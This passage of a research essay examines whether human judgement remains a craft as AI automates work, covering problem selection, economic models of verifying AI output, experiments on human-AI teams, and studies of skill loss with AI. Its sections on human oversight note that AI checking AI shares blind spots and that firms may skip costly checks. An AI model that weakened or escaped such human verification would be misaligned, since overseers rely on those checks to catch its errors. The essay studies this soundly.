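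The comparison with prompt engineering is imperfect. Prompt engineering made up for a defect in the models, so it lost its value when developers fixed it. People had to decide what to build long before AI existed, and they will still have to even if AI works perfectly. Su also offers no measurements of how well people and AI predict what the public will want.

The objection is stronger when taste means forecasting. Predictions about whether a product will sell can be checked, and a machine could learn from companies' decades of sales figures. If a product manager's value lies in guessing right slightly more often than other people, a better forecaster can replace them. But a founder cannot use forecasts to determine which of several promising products she wants to spend ten years on.

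### Choosing better and having the right to choose

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration that depends on a similar distinction. In the declaration, which Terence Tao posted on his blog, they object to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark and write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign that somebody had a new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify until students could learn it. AI can now produce a solution without anyone having the insight.

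One argument for having humans choose problems is that humans choose better questions than machines do. Another is that the choice belongs to humans because the aim is human understanding. The declaration supports the second argument. It says that mathematical training develops the ability to ask new questions, but not that AI will be bad at asking them.

Better AI could refute the claim about ability at any time, but it cannot refute the claim about purpose in the same way. A travel agent who knows every city in Europe better than the customer does still has to ask where the customer wants to go.

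Exercising the right to choose problems might also require skill. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack some crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. They cannot simply rely on mathematicians for answers, because they will ask the wrong questions. The same would apply if they asked a machine. If Cohn is right, somebody has to understand the last result well enough to choose the next question, and this could be skilled work for people like the interpreters in Chiang's story. AI may reduce the need for them, though, if it learns to recognise a badly chosen question and explain what is wrong with it.

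Several mathematicians doubt that the purpose of their profession is human understanding. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, says that mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. If a machine solves a problem first, mathematicians of the second kind lose the chance to do what they wanted.

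Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, replies that the profession has not treated understanding as its main goal either. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), similarly complains that departments count papers and journals compete for results. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes to change this by giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. That would at least give mathematicians a career reason to do the work that the declaration values.

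In the other response in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". This raises a harder problem for anyone who hopes to be paid for understanding. An engineering firm that needs an equation solved will pay for the solution, but it has a commercial reason to pay for human understanding only if Cohn is right that the firm needs it to decide what to ask next. Otherwise the money has to come from universities, governments or donors who value understanding for its own sake.

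### How many people could choose problems for a living

Nobody has a good count of the people who choose problems for a living, because nearly all of them do other work as well. Suppose a group of ten researchers spends a tenth of its time choosing questions and the rest answering them. If AI takes over the answering, one person can do all the choosing for the same number of projects, and the group has to start ten times as many to keep everyone busy.

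Software has grown by far more than that. When a project consists only of computation, as in TasteVal, people can afford many more attempts at $282 each. Medicine has less room to expand. Narayanan notes that clinical trials can need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A hospital cannot run ten times as many trials just because AI makes the analysis cheaper.

Mathematics might need more people to find questions, because AI is solving the existing ones. A single hard problem could once occupy hundreds of people for decades, but AI now solves open problems by the hundred. AI can also propose questions, however, as Claude did for the TASTE benchmark. People would then mostly choose from a machine's list, which takes less time than finding the questions.

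The rewards would probably go to relatively few people. In the example of the two designers, better software was worth nine times as much to the one who noticed more improvements. One well-chosen question can also direct the work of a whole field, and one well-chosen product can serve millions of customers, so there may be little demand for the thousandth-best person at choosing problems.

Problem selection could employ more people if the choices depended on local knowledge. Narayanan speculates that coding agents will make it sensible to write separate software for each team or person, whereas one product now serves billions. Someone would have to decide what each program should do. In the online shop, however, that might well be the owner, who already knows the customers and could decide in an afternoon. The programmer would keep a job only if the owner needed help to decide well, or needed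 someone to check that the machine had done what she asked.

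## Directing machines and answering for what they do

Steering a machine includes checking its work, which software engineers now spend much of their day doing. Their experience is therefore the best early evidence of what steering involves and how many people it could occupy.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three parts, which they call a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Deciding includes framing the problem, writing a specification and planning. Executing is designing and writing the program. Delivering means testing the program, fitting it into a customer's systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails. An engineer moves back and forth between the three and needs to understand both the code and the business throughout.

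In the double-charge example, AI could write the code for the order identifiers in minutes, but somebody still has to make sure the change doesn't lose orders already in progress, and answer to the shop's owner if it does.

Narayanan puts execution at about a third of the work before coding agents arrived. If AI makes that third free and instant and changes nothing else, Amdahl's law limits output per worker to

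1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times its old level. The result depends heavily on the estimate. With the lowest and highest shares of coding time that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 9% and 61%, the limit would be 1.1 or 2.6.

They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents increased the number of lines written eightfold, but releases rose by only 30%. If execution had become eight times as fast, the same formula would predict a rise of 41%. The match is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of work and releases vary in size, but finished software clearly increased much less than code did.

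A limit of 1.5 also restricts how many jobs could be lost. Two engineers could do the work of three, so a third of the jobs could go if customers wanted no more software than before, but none would if they wanted 50% more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei told journalists companies can either do the same with fewer resources or do more with the same resources, but that the second option "requires creativity". Employment of American software engineers is still growing, although Federal Reserve economists whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimate that it is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

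### Rowing a boat and steering a ship

In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan compares this change with the history of ships. In a rowing boat, the people who row also choose the direction, so steering is not a separate job. Once engines moved the ship, people specialised in navigating and controlling it, and a modern ship may have dozens of such roles. Sailors no longer needed to be strong. Narayanan similarly expects technical skill to lose prestige among AI researchers and judgement to gain it. He suggests perhaps half the papers at a machine-learning conference should be about evaluating AI systems. He also opposes automating peer review, because researchers would be giving AI control over the direction of their field.

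The comparison is less encouraging about the number of jobs. An Athenian trireme had 170 rowers, while a container ship crosses an ocean with a crew of about 25. Engines left plenty of work for sailors only because trade grew so much. Unlike an engine, an AI model can also plan the route.

If AI does all of the execution and half of the deciding and delivering, a third of the old work is left, and the limit on output per worker rises from 1.5 to 3 times its original level. If AI does nine tenths of the deciding and delivering, the limit is 15 times the original level. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human decisions move up a level, which explains why the remaining decisions would be valuable, but not why they would occupy many people.

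Some research already needs very little human work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review the experiments on how well people and AI work together. The researchers wrote the rules for which studies to include. The agents screened 15,495 papers, selected about 2,400 for a full reading and extracted results from 420. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps, and an AI model from a different company checked separate samples. The researchers take full responsibility for the conclusions, but they call their own checks a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. Checking everything by hand would have taken up much of the time that the agents saved.

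### Checking as the limit on growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this problem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) In the model, a machine can usefully take over a task only if two conditions hold. The machine must do the task for less than a person's wage, and a person must be able to check the result for less than the result is worth. This gives four kinds of task:

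| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Machine work adds to real output only in the safe industrial zone. If people do *h* units of such work themselves, machines offer *m* units, and people can afford to check a share *s* of the machines' work, the useful total is

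*h* + *sm*

Suppose machines produce 100 units of work and people can check 30% of them, so 30 units count. If the machines' output grows tenfold while the share people can check falls to 3%, still only 30 units count. Growth then depends on how much people can check, however cheap the machines become.

Catalini and colleagues expect the share to fall because computing power and data keep making automation cheaper, while the cost of checking depends on people. They write that cost as

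*wt* / *S*

where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is the time before events reveal whether the result was right, and *S* is the checker's experience. Software can report a coding error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to find out whether an investment was sound. An experienced person can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the wait. People get that experience mainly by doing the work, however, so a firm can't replace one expert with several beginners. Experts are also expensive. At the same wage, a checker with twice the experience halves the cost of a check, but if she charges three times as much, the check costs 50% more.

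Checkers also have limited time, and someone who can judge one agent's report cannot read the reports of a hundred. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect checking to remain scarce even if AI acquires the opportunity judgment and payoff judgment that Agrawal and colleagues treat as human abilities.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems share blind spots. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. On the study's questions, the errors of two leading AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a panel of three people. But even at 0.60, a second model would catch many of the first one's mistakes.

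The claim that checking will stay human is also partly true by definition. Once a machine can do a check reliably, as when software runs a test, that check counts as execution in the model. People are left with whatever machines can't yet check, however much or little that is. In mathematics it may be little, since the software Lean can already check a proof's logic.

Scarcity also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for checking. A firm that skips it saves the whole cost, while its customers and the public bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards unchecked work unless the law makes them liable for the damage.

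### Whether people improve the machine's work

A human check is worth adding only if it makes the result better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

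The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on their performance by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. One of the studies shows both effects, using AI of the same accuracy for two tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

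Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, so someone who was worse at the task than the machine could still overrule it.

The effect also depended on the task. Combining people and AI worsened performance when they had to choose between given options. It improved performance slightly when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, though there were too few results to rule out chance.

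The automated review of October 2026 includes 1,955 results on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It also found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the advantage.

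Two studies looked at the kind of judgement that overseeing AI requires. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and an AI model questions ranging from factual knowledge to detecting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using the people's and the AI's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy only to 69.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

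Shi and colleagues chose questions on which AI still makes many mistakes, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people got 62.5% right and the AI 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, so the people had a good deal to add. But none of the methods for combining the answers came close to that score. Working alone, the panels were right on 36.7% of the questions that the AI got wrong. When they saw three suggested answers from the AI, they were right on only 20.6%. The comparison cannot prove that the suggestions caused the drop, but if they did, it would be a serious problem for any job that consists of catching a machine's errors.

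Most of these people were online workers with no special training, and a craft takes years to learn. The evidence on experts is mixed. In The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika, an executive at Google, describe trials with 2,133 difficult medical cases. Doctors who saw AI models' suggestions diagnosed about 85% more cases correctly than doctors alone, and 15 to 20% more than AI alone. But radiologists who used a tool called CheXpert became no more accurate on average, even though the tool alone was more accurate than two thirds of them. They often overruled its high-confidence predictions and followed its less confident ones.

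### Tools that leave the expert something to do

Autor and Manyika blame this partly on the tool. They distinguish automation tools, which replace the user's expertise (an automatic gearbox, for example), from collaboration tools, which require it (a stethoscope). CheXpert was an automation tool that could not do the whole job. It read scans without the patient's history and gave radiologists no way to discuss a disagreement, so they could only accept or reject its answer.

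Aircraft have both kinds of tool. A head-up display shows the plane's speed and direction on a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who keeps flying. An autopilot flies the plane until it meets a problem it can't handle, then returns control to the crew. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors. The crew, out of practice at flying by hand and faced with many warnings, stalled a plane that could still fly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described in 1983 how automation can leave operators out of practice.

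The same person can therefore be a skilled worker with one tool and a poor emergency backup for another. Whether directing machines becomes a craft depends partly on how companies design them.

### What the new skill would consist of

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, use "orchestration expertise" to mean the ability to guide AI, assess its work and take responsibility for the result, even when the person could not have produced it. They describe three stages in acquiring this expertise, mainly through the case of Maya, an accountant with fifteen years' experience at a restaurant chain.

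In the first stage, awakening, people realise that their existing expertise is no longer enough. Maya's managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a program she had never used. She thought she would need two years of courses just to become a beginner.

In the second stage, calibration, the worker learns through practice when to trust the machine. Maya began by pasting in code from ChatGPT, and nothing worked. She then started asking ChatGPT to explain the steps and comparing each result with spreadsheets and accounts she knew were right. She noticed when she got figures for the whole financial year instead of the particular days she had asked for. A financial controller in Mexico City, whom she found through a WhatsApp group, helped her organise the data.

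The third stage, reimagination, means asking whether the job should keep its present form. Maya had not reached this stage, but Rousse and Scapini give the example of IKEA. When an AI assistant took over routine customer queries, the company retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior-design advisers.

Maya is one author's anonymised client, so her single case illustrates the stages but doesn't test them. It also suggests that the new part of the skill may be quick to learn and short-lived. What she learned about ChatGPT's typical mistakes could lose its value with the next model, as prompt engineering did. Her knowledge of what a restaurant's revenue should look like, which is part of the old craft of accounting, will last longer.

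Software offers better evidence that this kind of judgement affects the result. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of open-source programmers who agreed to let researchers record their work with coding agents. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the programmers' saved work. Code accepted with little supervision introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code written without AI. The programmers volunteered, so they may not be typical. But programmers who discard more than half of what the machine writes are doing much more than approving it.

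### Competence and authority

As with choosing problems, people might go on directing machines because they are good at it or because they have the right to do it. If skill is the only reason, their role lasts only while they improve the result. Centaur chess, in which a person and a computer played as a team, ended when the person stopped improving the moves. People who direct machines by right can continue for as long as they insist on it, even if the machine would do better without them.

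Susskind presents the argument for authority as one about the "moral limits" to automation. Many people believe that a human being ought to decide whether to fire a weapon, pass a serious sentence or end life-sustaining treatment. Some hold that only people are capable of moral judgement, which a machine can merely imitate. Others say that only a person can be responsible for a decision. Still others believe that a defendant is owed judgement by a fellow human being, who shares the defendant's nature and could in principle be in the defendant's place.

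All these reasons concern how somebody makes a decision, not how good it is. Susskind thinks this determines how long the limit will last. If people want a human judge because human decisions are easier to explain, the same reason will favour a machine once it can explain its decisions better than a judge who relies on experience and intuition, which may happen one day. If people think a human should pass sentence however good the alternative is, improving the machines won't prove them wrong, but people may still change their minds when they see how many mistakes a machine would prevent.

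In the experiments, when AI alone did better than people alone, giving people the final word made the results considerably worse. A society that insists on human judges may therefore have to accept more wrongful convictions and defend that choice to the people convicted.

Narayanan extends the case for human authority to whole companies. He thinks it would be a disaster for dignity and democracy if AI owned and ran firms and hired and fired people, even if the AI had good aims. Rousse and Scapini worry about a world in which nobody is left to hear a complaint. For them, taking responsibility means promising to stand behind the work, repair it if it fails and make amends.

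Authority alone does not make a craft. A law can require a human signature on every medical diagnosis, but a doctor can sign diagnoses without reading them. The signature keeps a person in the job and gives patients someone to sue. But if the doctor cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, her judgement does not shape the result, and by the definition used here she is not practising a craft. She also cannot keep the promise that Rousse and Scapini describe, except by paying compensation.

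An overseer doesn't need to know how to do the work herself. Sennett's conductor may not play the violin, but he can hear what is wrong with the strings and knows what to ask for. An auditor judges a company's accounts from samples, without redoing the bookkeeping. Both have a craft, because they can recognise a fault and get it corrected.

Maya is in a partly similar position with the code for her reports. She can catch an error that changes a figure she already knows. She would probably miss one that leaves today's figures correct but produces wrong ones next year, when the chain opens a restaurant in a country with another currency. She can judge the accounts because she worked on them for fifteen years before asking a machine for help, but she can't judge the program.

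## Whether judgement can be learned without doing the work

Maya learned accounting by doing it. An accountant who starts today may have AI prepare the accounts from the first week, and would have to learn to recognise a wrong figure some other way.

Engineers faced this problem long before generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers handled routine control and people monitored them. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target, corrects, and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

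Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge of how an industrial plant behaves only by using that knowledge and finding out whether they were right, and that those who learn it purely in a classroom will not understand or remember much. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and there was some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors would not have.

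Bainbridge was making a forecast and had no data on the successors. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but that the problems remained. The same doubt applies to the hope that people will move up to directing AI, because nearly everyone who directs coding agents well in 2026 learned to program before the agents existed.

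### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrong

Bainbridge's operators risked deskilling, which means losing a skill they once had. Their successors faced never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned from. Beginners may also learn the machine's mistakes. If a coding agent always fixes double charges by blocking repeat payments, a junior programmer could assume this is the normal fix and never consider giving each order an identifier.

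Workers who have lost a skill can probably recover some of it by practising. Beginners who never had the skill may not know what they are missing, and those who learned it incorrectly may feel perfectly competent.

Some striking evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of examinations that doctors performed without AI. The detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, after AI assistance was introduced. But the study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

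There is less evidence about whether people learn mistakes from AI. Yao also cites an experiment in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses when AI gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice. But these doctors had the advice in front of them, so the experiment does not establish that they would repeat the mistake later without it.

### Which lower skills people can do without

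People have given up many lower-level skills with no obvious harm. Most programmers never learn assembly language, and few adults do long division by hand. If judgement always depended on having done the lower-level work, compilers should have done serious harm to programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, accept part of this argument, although their experiment found that AI harmed learning. They expect remembering a command's exact syntax to matter less than designing the whole system.

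Reading and writing show why some skills are easier to drop than others. Writers once had to know how to cut a quill, and they lost nothing when they stopped. Children sound out letters to learn to read, but fluent adults seldom need to. Readers of any age rely on their vocabulary in every sentence.

Experts can hand a machine the work that they needed only to develop their judgement, but beginners still have to do that work themselves. Senior programmers who work well without writing code prove only that their judgement doesn't depend on continuing to code. Juniors might still need to write code to develop theirs.

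Assembly language, like the quill, turned out to be dispensable. Compilers were reliable enough that programmers rarely had to inspect their output, and people could practise program design directly, because a badly designed program causes trouble that its author can see. Mental arithmetic is a more mixed case. People no longer need to be quick at long division, but they still need to be able to estimate. Although a calculator doesn't make mistakes, its user may type an extra zero, and somebody with no feeling for the size of numbers will not notice that a bill for £48 has become £480.

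Coding agents are not yet reliable, since the programmers in the study described earlier discarded more than half of what their agents wrote. If agents become as reliable as compilers, many coding skills could become obsolete. Yao argues that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but that catching its errors on harder tasks takes human expertise.

Compilers and calculators left higher-order thinking to people. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that education has coped with new technology by moving students on to such thinking, and that students now delegate much of it to AI. In Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations with AI, students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). These figures describe what students asked for and don't measure what they failed to learn, but creating and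 analysing are close to the skills people would need to move up to higher-order work.

### Experiments on learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether programmers still learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 of them, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

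The AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without it, so the 17% difference the paper reports is in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The paper's raw gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is slightly smaller, about 15 percentage points. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

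The quiz tested whether people could find faults, read code and understand the library's main ideas, which are skills they would need to supervise a machine. It excluded writing code by design. The largest gap was in finding faults. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them how Trio fails. Dealing with errors may therefore at least help people develop the judgement needed to steer a machine, even if remembering commands does not.

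Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 participants. In one, people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

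This comparison was slightly unfair because Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that filter with the AI's help. A larger second experiment therefore tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. The harm looks real but modest, and it appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes with AI.

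Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI. Those who could scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken straight afterwards without AI. Some of them broke the rules during that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain.

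A week later, the students were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead of the other group, about half the original gain in points. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The students also wrote a second essay without AI, and graders rated it somewhat higher than the other group's.

The results of a logic-puzzle experiment fall between these. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, analysed 124 people who arranged six objects in order according to a set of clues. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could pay a small number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. Everyone worked alone before and after. The table gives the improvement in objects placed correctly per minute:

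| Group | Average requests for help | Improvement from first to last phase |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

People learned less when help was easier to get, as the pessimist would expect, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the group with the easiest access to help and the group with no AI met only a lenient statistical standard. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, and the group with the easiest access was only slower. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment could not test whether people learn a machine's mistakes.

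### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that learning was their main task and gave them a prize-draw ticket for each correct answer. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how well they did, and Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to work as fast as they could. Someone who only wants to finish has little reason to study an answer that is already correct.

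Students in the Contractor and Reyes experiment also had a fixed amount of time, and nearly all of them used it. AI saved them some writing, so they spent more of the session reading and searching. At work, people might spend the saved time on more tasks instead. If a beginner learns an amount *k* from each task and completes *n* tasks an hour, she learns

*k* × *n*

an hour. Suppose an agent lets her finish ten times as many tasks but she learns only a fifth as much from each. She still learns twice as much per hour. This is the most promising argument for learning a craft through AI, because a junior could see more cases in one year than her predecessors saw in five. Shen and Tamkin's results do not support it, since the AI group saved about 8% of the time and scored a quarter lower. With a faster agent *n* would be higher, but Anthropic expects agents to harm learning more than the chat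 assistant did, so *k* might be lower too. If she learns nothing from the tasks, doing more of them will not help.

The tests also measured different kinds of learning. A good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people get better at fractions mainly by doing them. The hunch that led the programmer to check connection speeds seems closer to a practised skill than to knowledge of a topic. The bad results from the fraction experiments may therefore be a better guide to craft than the good results from the essay experiment.

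How people used the AI seems to matter too. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| What the programmers did | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
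| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The top two participants wrote almost no code themselves, yet did better than the average programmer working without AI. Two people are far too few to draw a conclusion from, but if larger studies confirmed the result, it would suggest that people can learn to judge code without writing it, as long as they make an effort to understand it.

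The fraction experiments fit the same pattern. In the second, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays at first, but the advantage was gone a week later.

In all three studies, however, the participants chose how to use the AI. People who ask for explanations may be more interested or more able, and might have learned more anyway. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such differences matter. Participants who had access to AI but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had access. Neither group used AI, so using it cannot explain the gap. The same problem applies to Wu and colleagues' finding that people who spent more of their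 time reasoning alone improved more, while the number of requests for help made no difference.

Other experiments did assign people at random to different kinds of help. In the best known, Bastani and colleagues studied about a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics. Fan reports that an ordinary chatbot raised their practice results by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice results by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

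Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments, including this one, that steered randomly chosen learners away from getting answers. In four of them, those learners did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. That is better evidence that the type of help matters, but Fan points out that researchers can assign only an interface or a set of instructions, not how learners think. A student can click through hints without thinking, or carefully check a complete answer.

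### Months and years of use

Shen and Tamkin's session lasted 35 minutes, and ten thousand hours of practice is about 17,000 times as long. A small loss of learning in that session could disappear once the programmer meets the same idea again, or it could grow because later lessons depend on earlier ones. Only longer studies can show which happens.

Some experiments have lasted weeks or months. Fan describes one by Barcaui with 120 undergraduates. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe another that followed 54 adults through three essay-writing sessions over four months. Those who wrote with AI were worse at recalling quotations from their essays just afterwards, but that doesn't establish a lasting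 loss of ability.

The experiment closest to a craft lasted three months and involved practising patent lawyers. Yao reports that AI improved their drafts while they used it. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had access, but the junior lawyers on average did not. More of the juniors' results were either good or poor, so AI may have helped some of them learn and kept others from learning. The senior lawyers may have benefited because they already had the judgement to see why a suggested clause was good. If so, learning from AI depends on experience, as supervising it does.

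A workplace study that Yao cites is also encouraging. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when call-centre workers' AI assistant stopped working for a while, they still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they got it. The workers seem to have learned something from its suggestions, although they need far less training than lawyers.

Yao's own study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of the programming website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users practise on set problems and enter contests that determine their ratings. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts at each problem, and fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users whose practice showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

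The loss was smaller, and could have been due to chance, among users who had also entered elite contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. In one of these contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted further towards the traces tended to belong to higher-scoring teams. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise better.

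That is plausible but unproven. Strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt, and the shift in practice did not clearly coincide with the release of ChatGPT or the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A 6% smaller gain is also far from the collapse of a craft. However, Codeforces attracts people who practise voluntarily, and workers with deadlines may give up more of their practice.

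Another study compares two kinds of problem, so it does not depend on guessing which students used AI. On an American mathematics platform, students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but problems that depended on graphs were harder to copy. Walker, Fesler and colleagues report in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review, that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Changes that affected all mathematics teaching, such as school closures, cannot easily explain this difference.

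The Stanford researchers searched a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. None of the studies shows whether any gains last long term. In the review's March edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) noted that much of the research took place under constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment.

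Averages across the wider literature are not a safe substitute. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that combine earlier results on AI in education. All were favourable to AI, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer review had missed.

### Practice without the job

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a plant basically behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so trainees should learn general strategies for unfamiliar problems instead of a fixed response to each known fault.

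Software firms could do something similar with old faults. A trainee would get the complaints and the error log from the double-charge case, commit to a diagnosis, and only then see what the cause had been. She could work through dozens of such cases in the time one takes to turn up naturally. She would still make the judgement herself and find out whether she was right, which is how Bainbridge thought people acquire this kind of knowledge. Chess players have long had similar practice against computers, which take the opponent's place and leave players to do their own thinking. Yao cites research which found that this training raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, with most of the benefit going to weaker players.

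AI can also coach people. In an experiment that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. But beginners can get too little help as well as too much. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who were told by the AI what to change were about three times as likely to revise their work as those who got only questions to reflect on.

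People can therefore probably learn some judgement without doing the whole job, if they keep making their own attempts and find out how they turned out. Nobody has yet trained a lawyer or an engineer this way from beginner to expert, and such exercises leave out much of a real job. For example, the trainee with the old error log knows there is a fault to find, and no customer is waiting for her.

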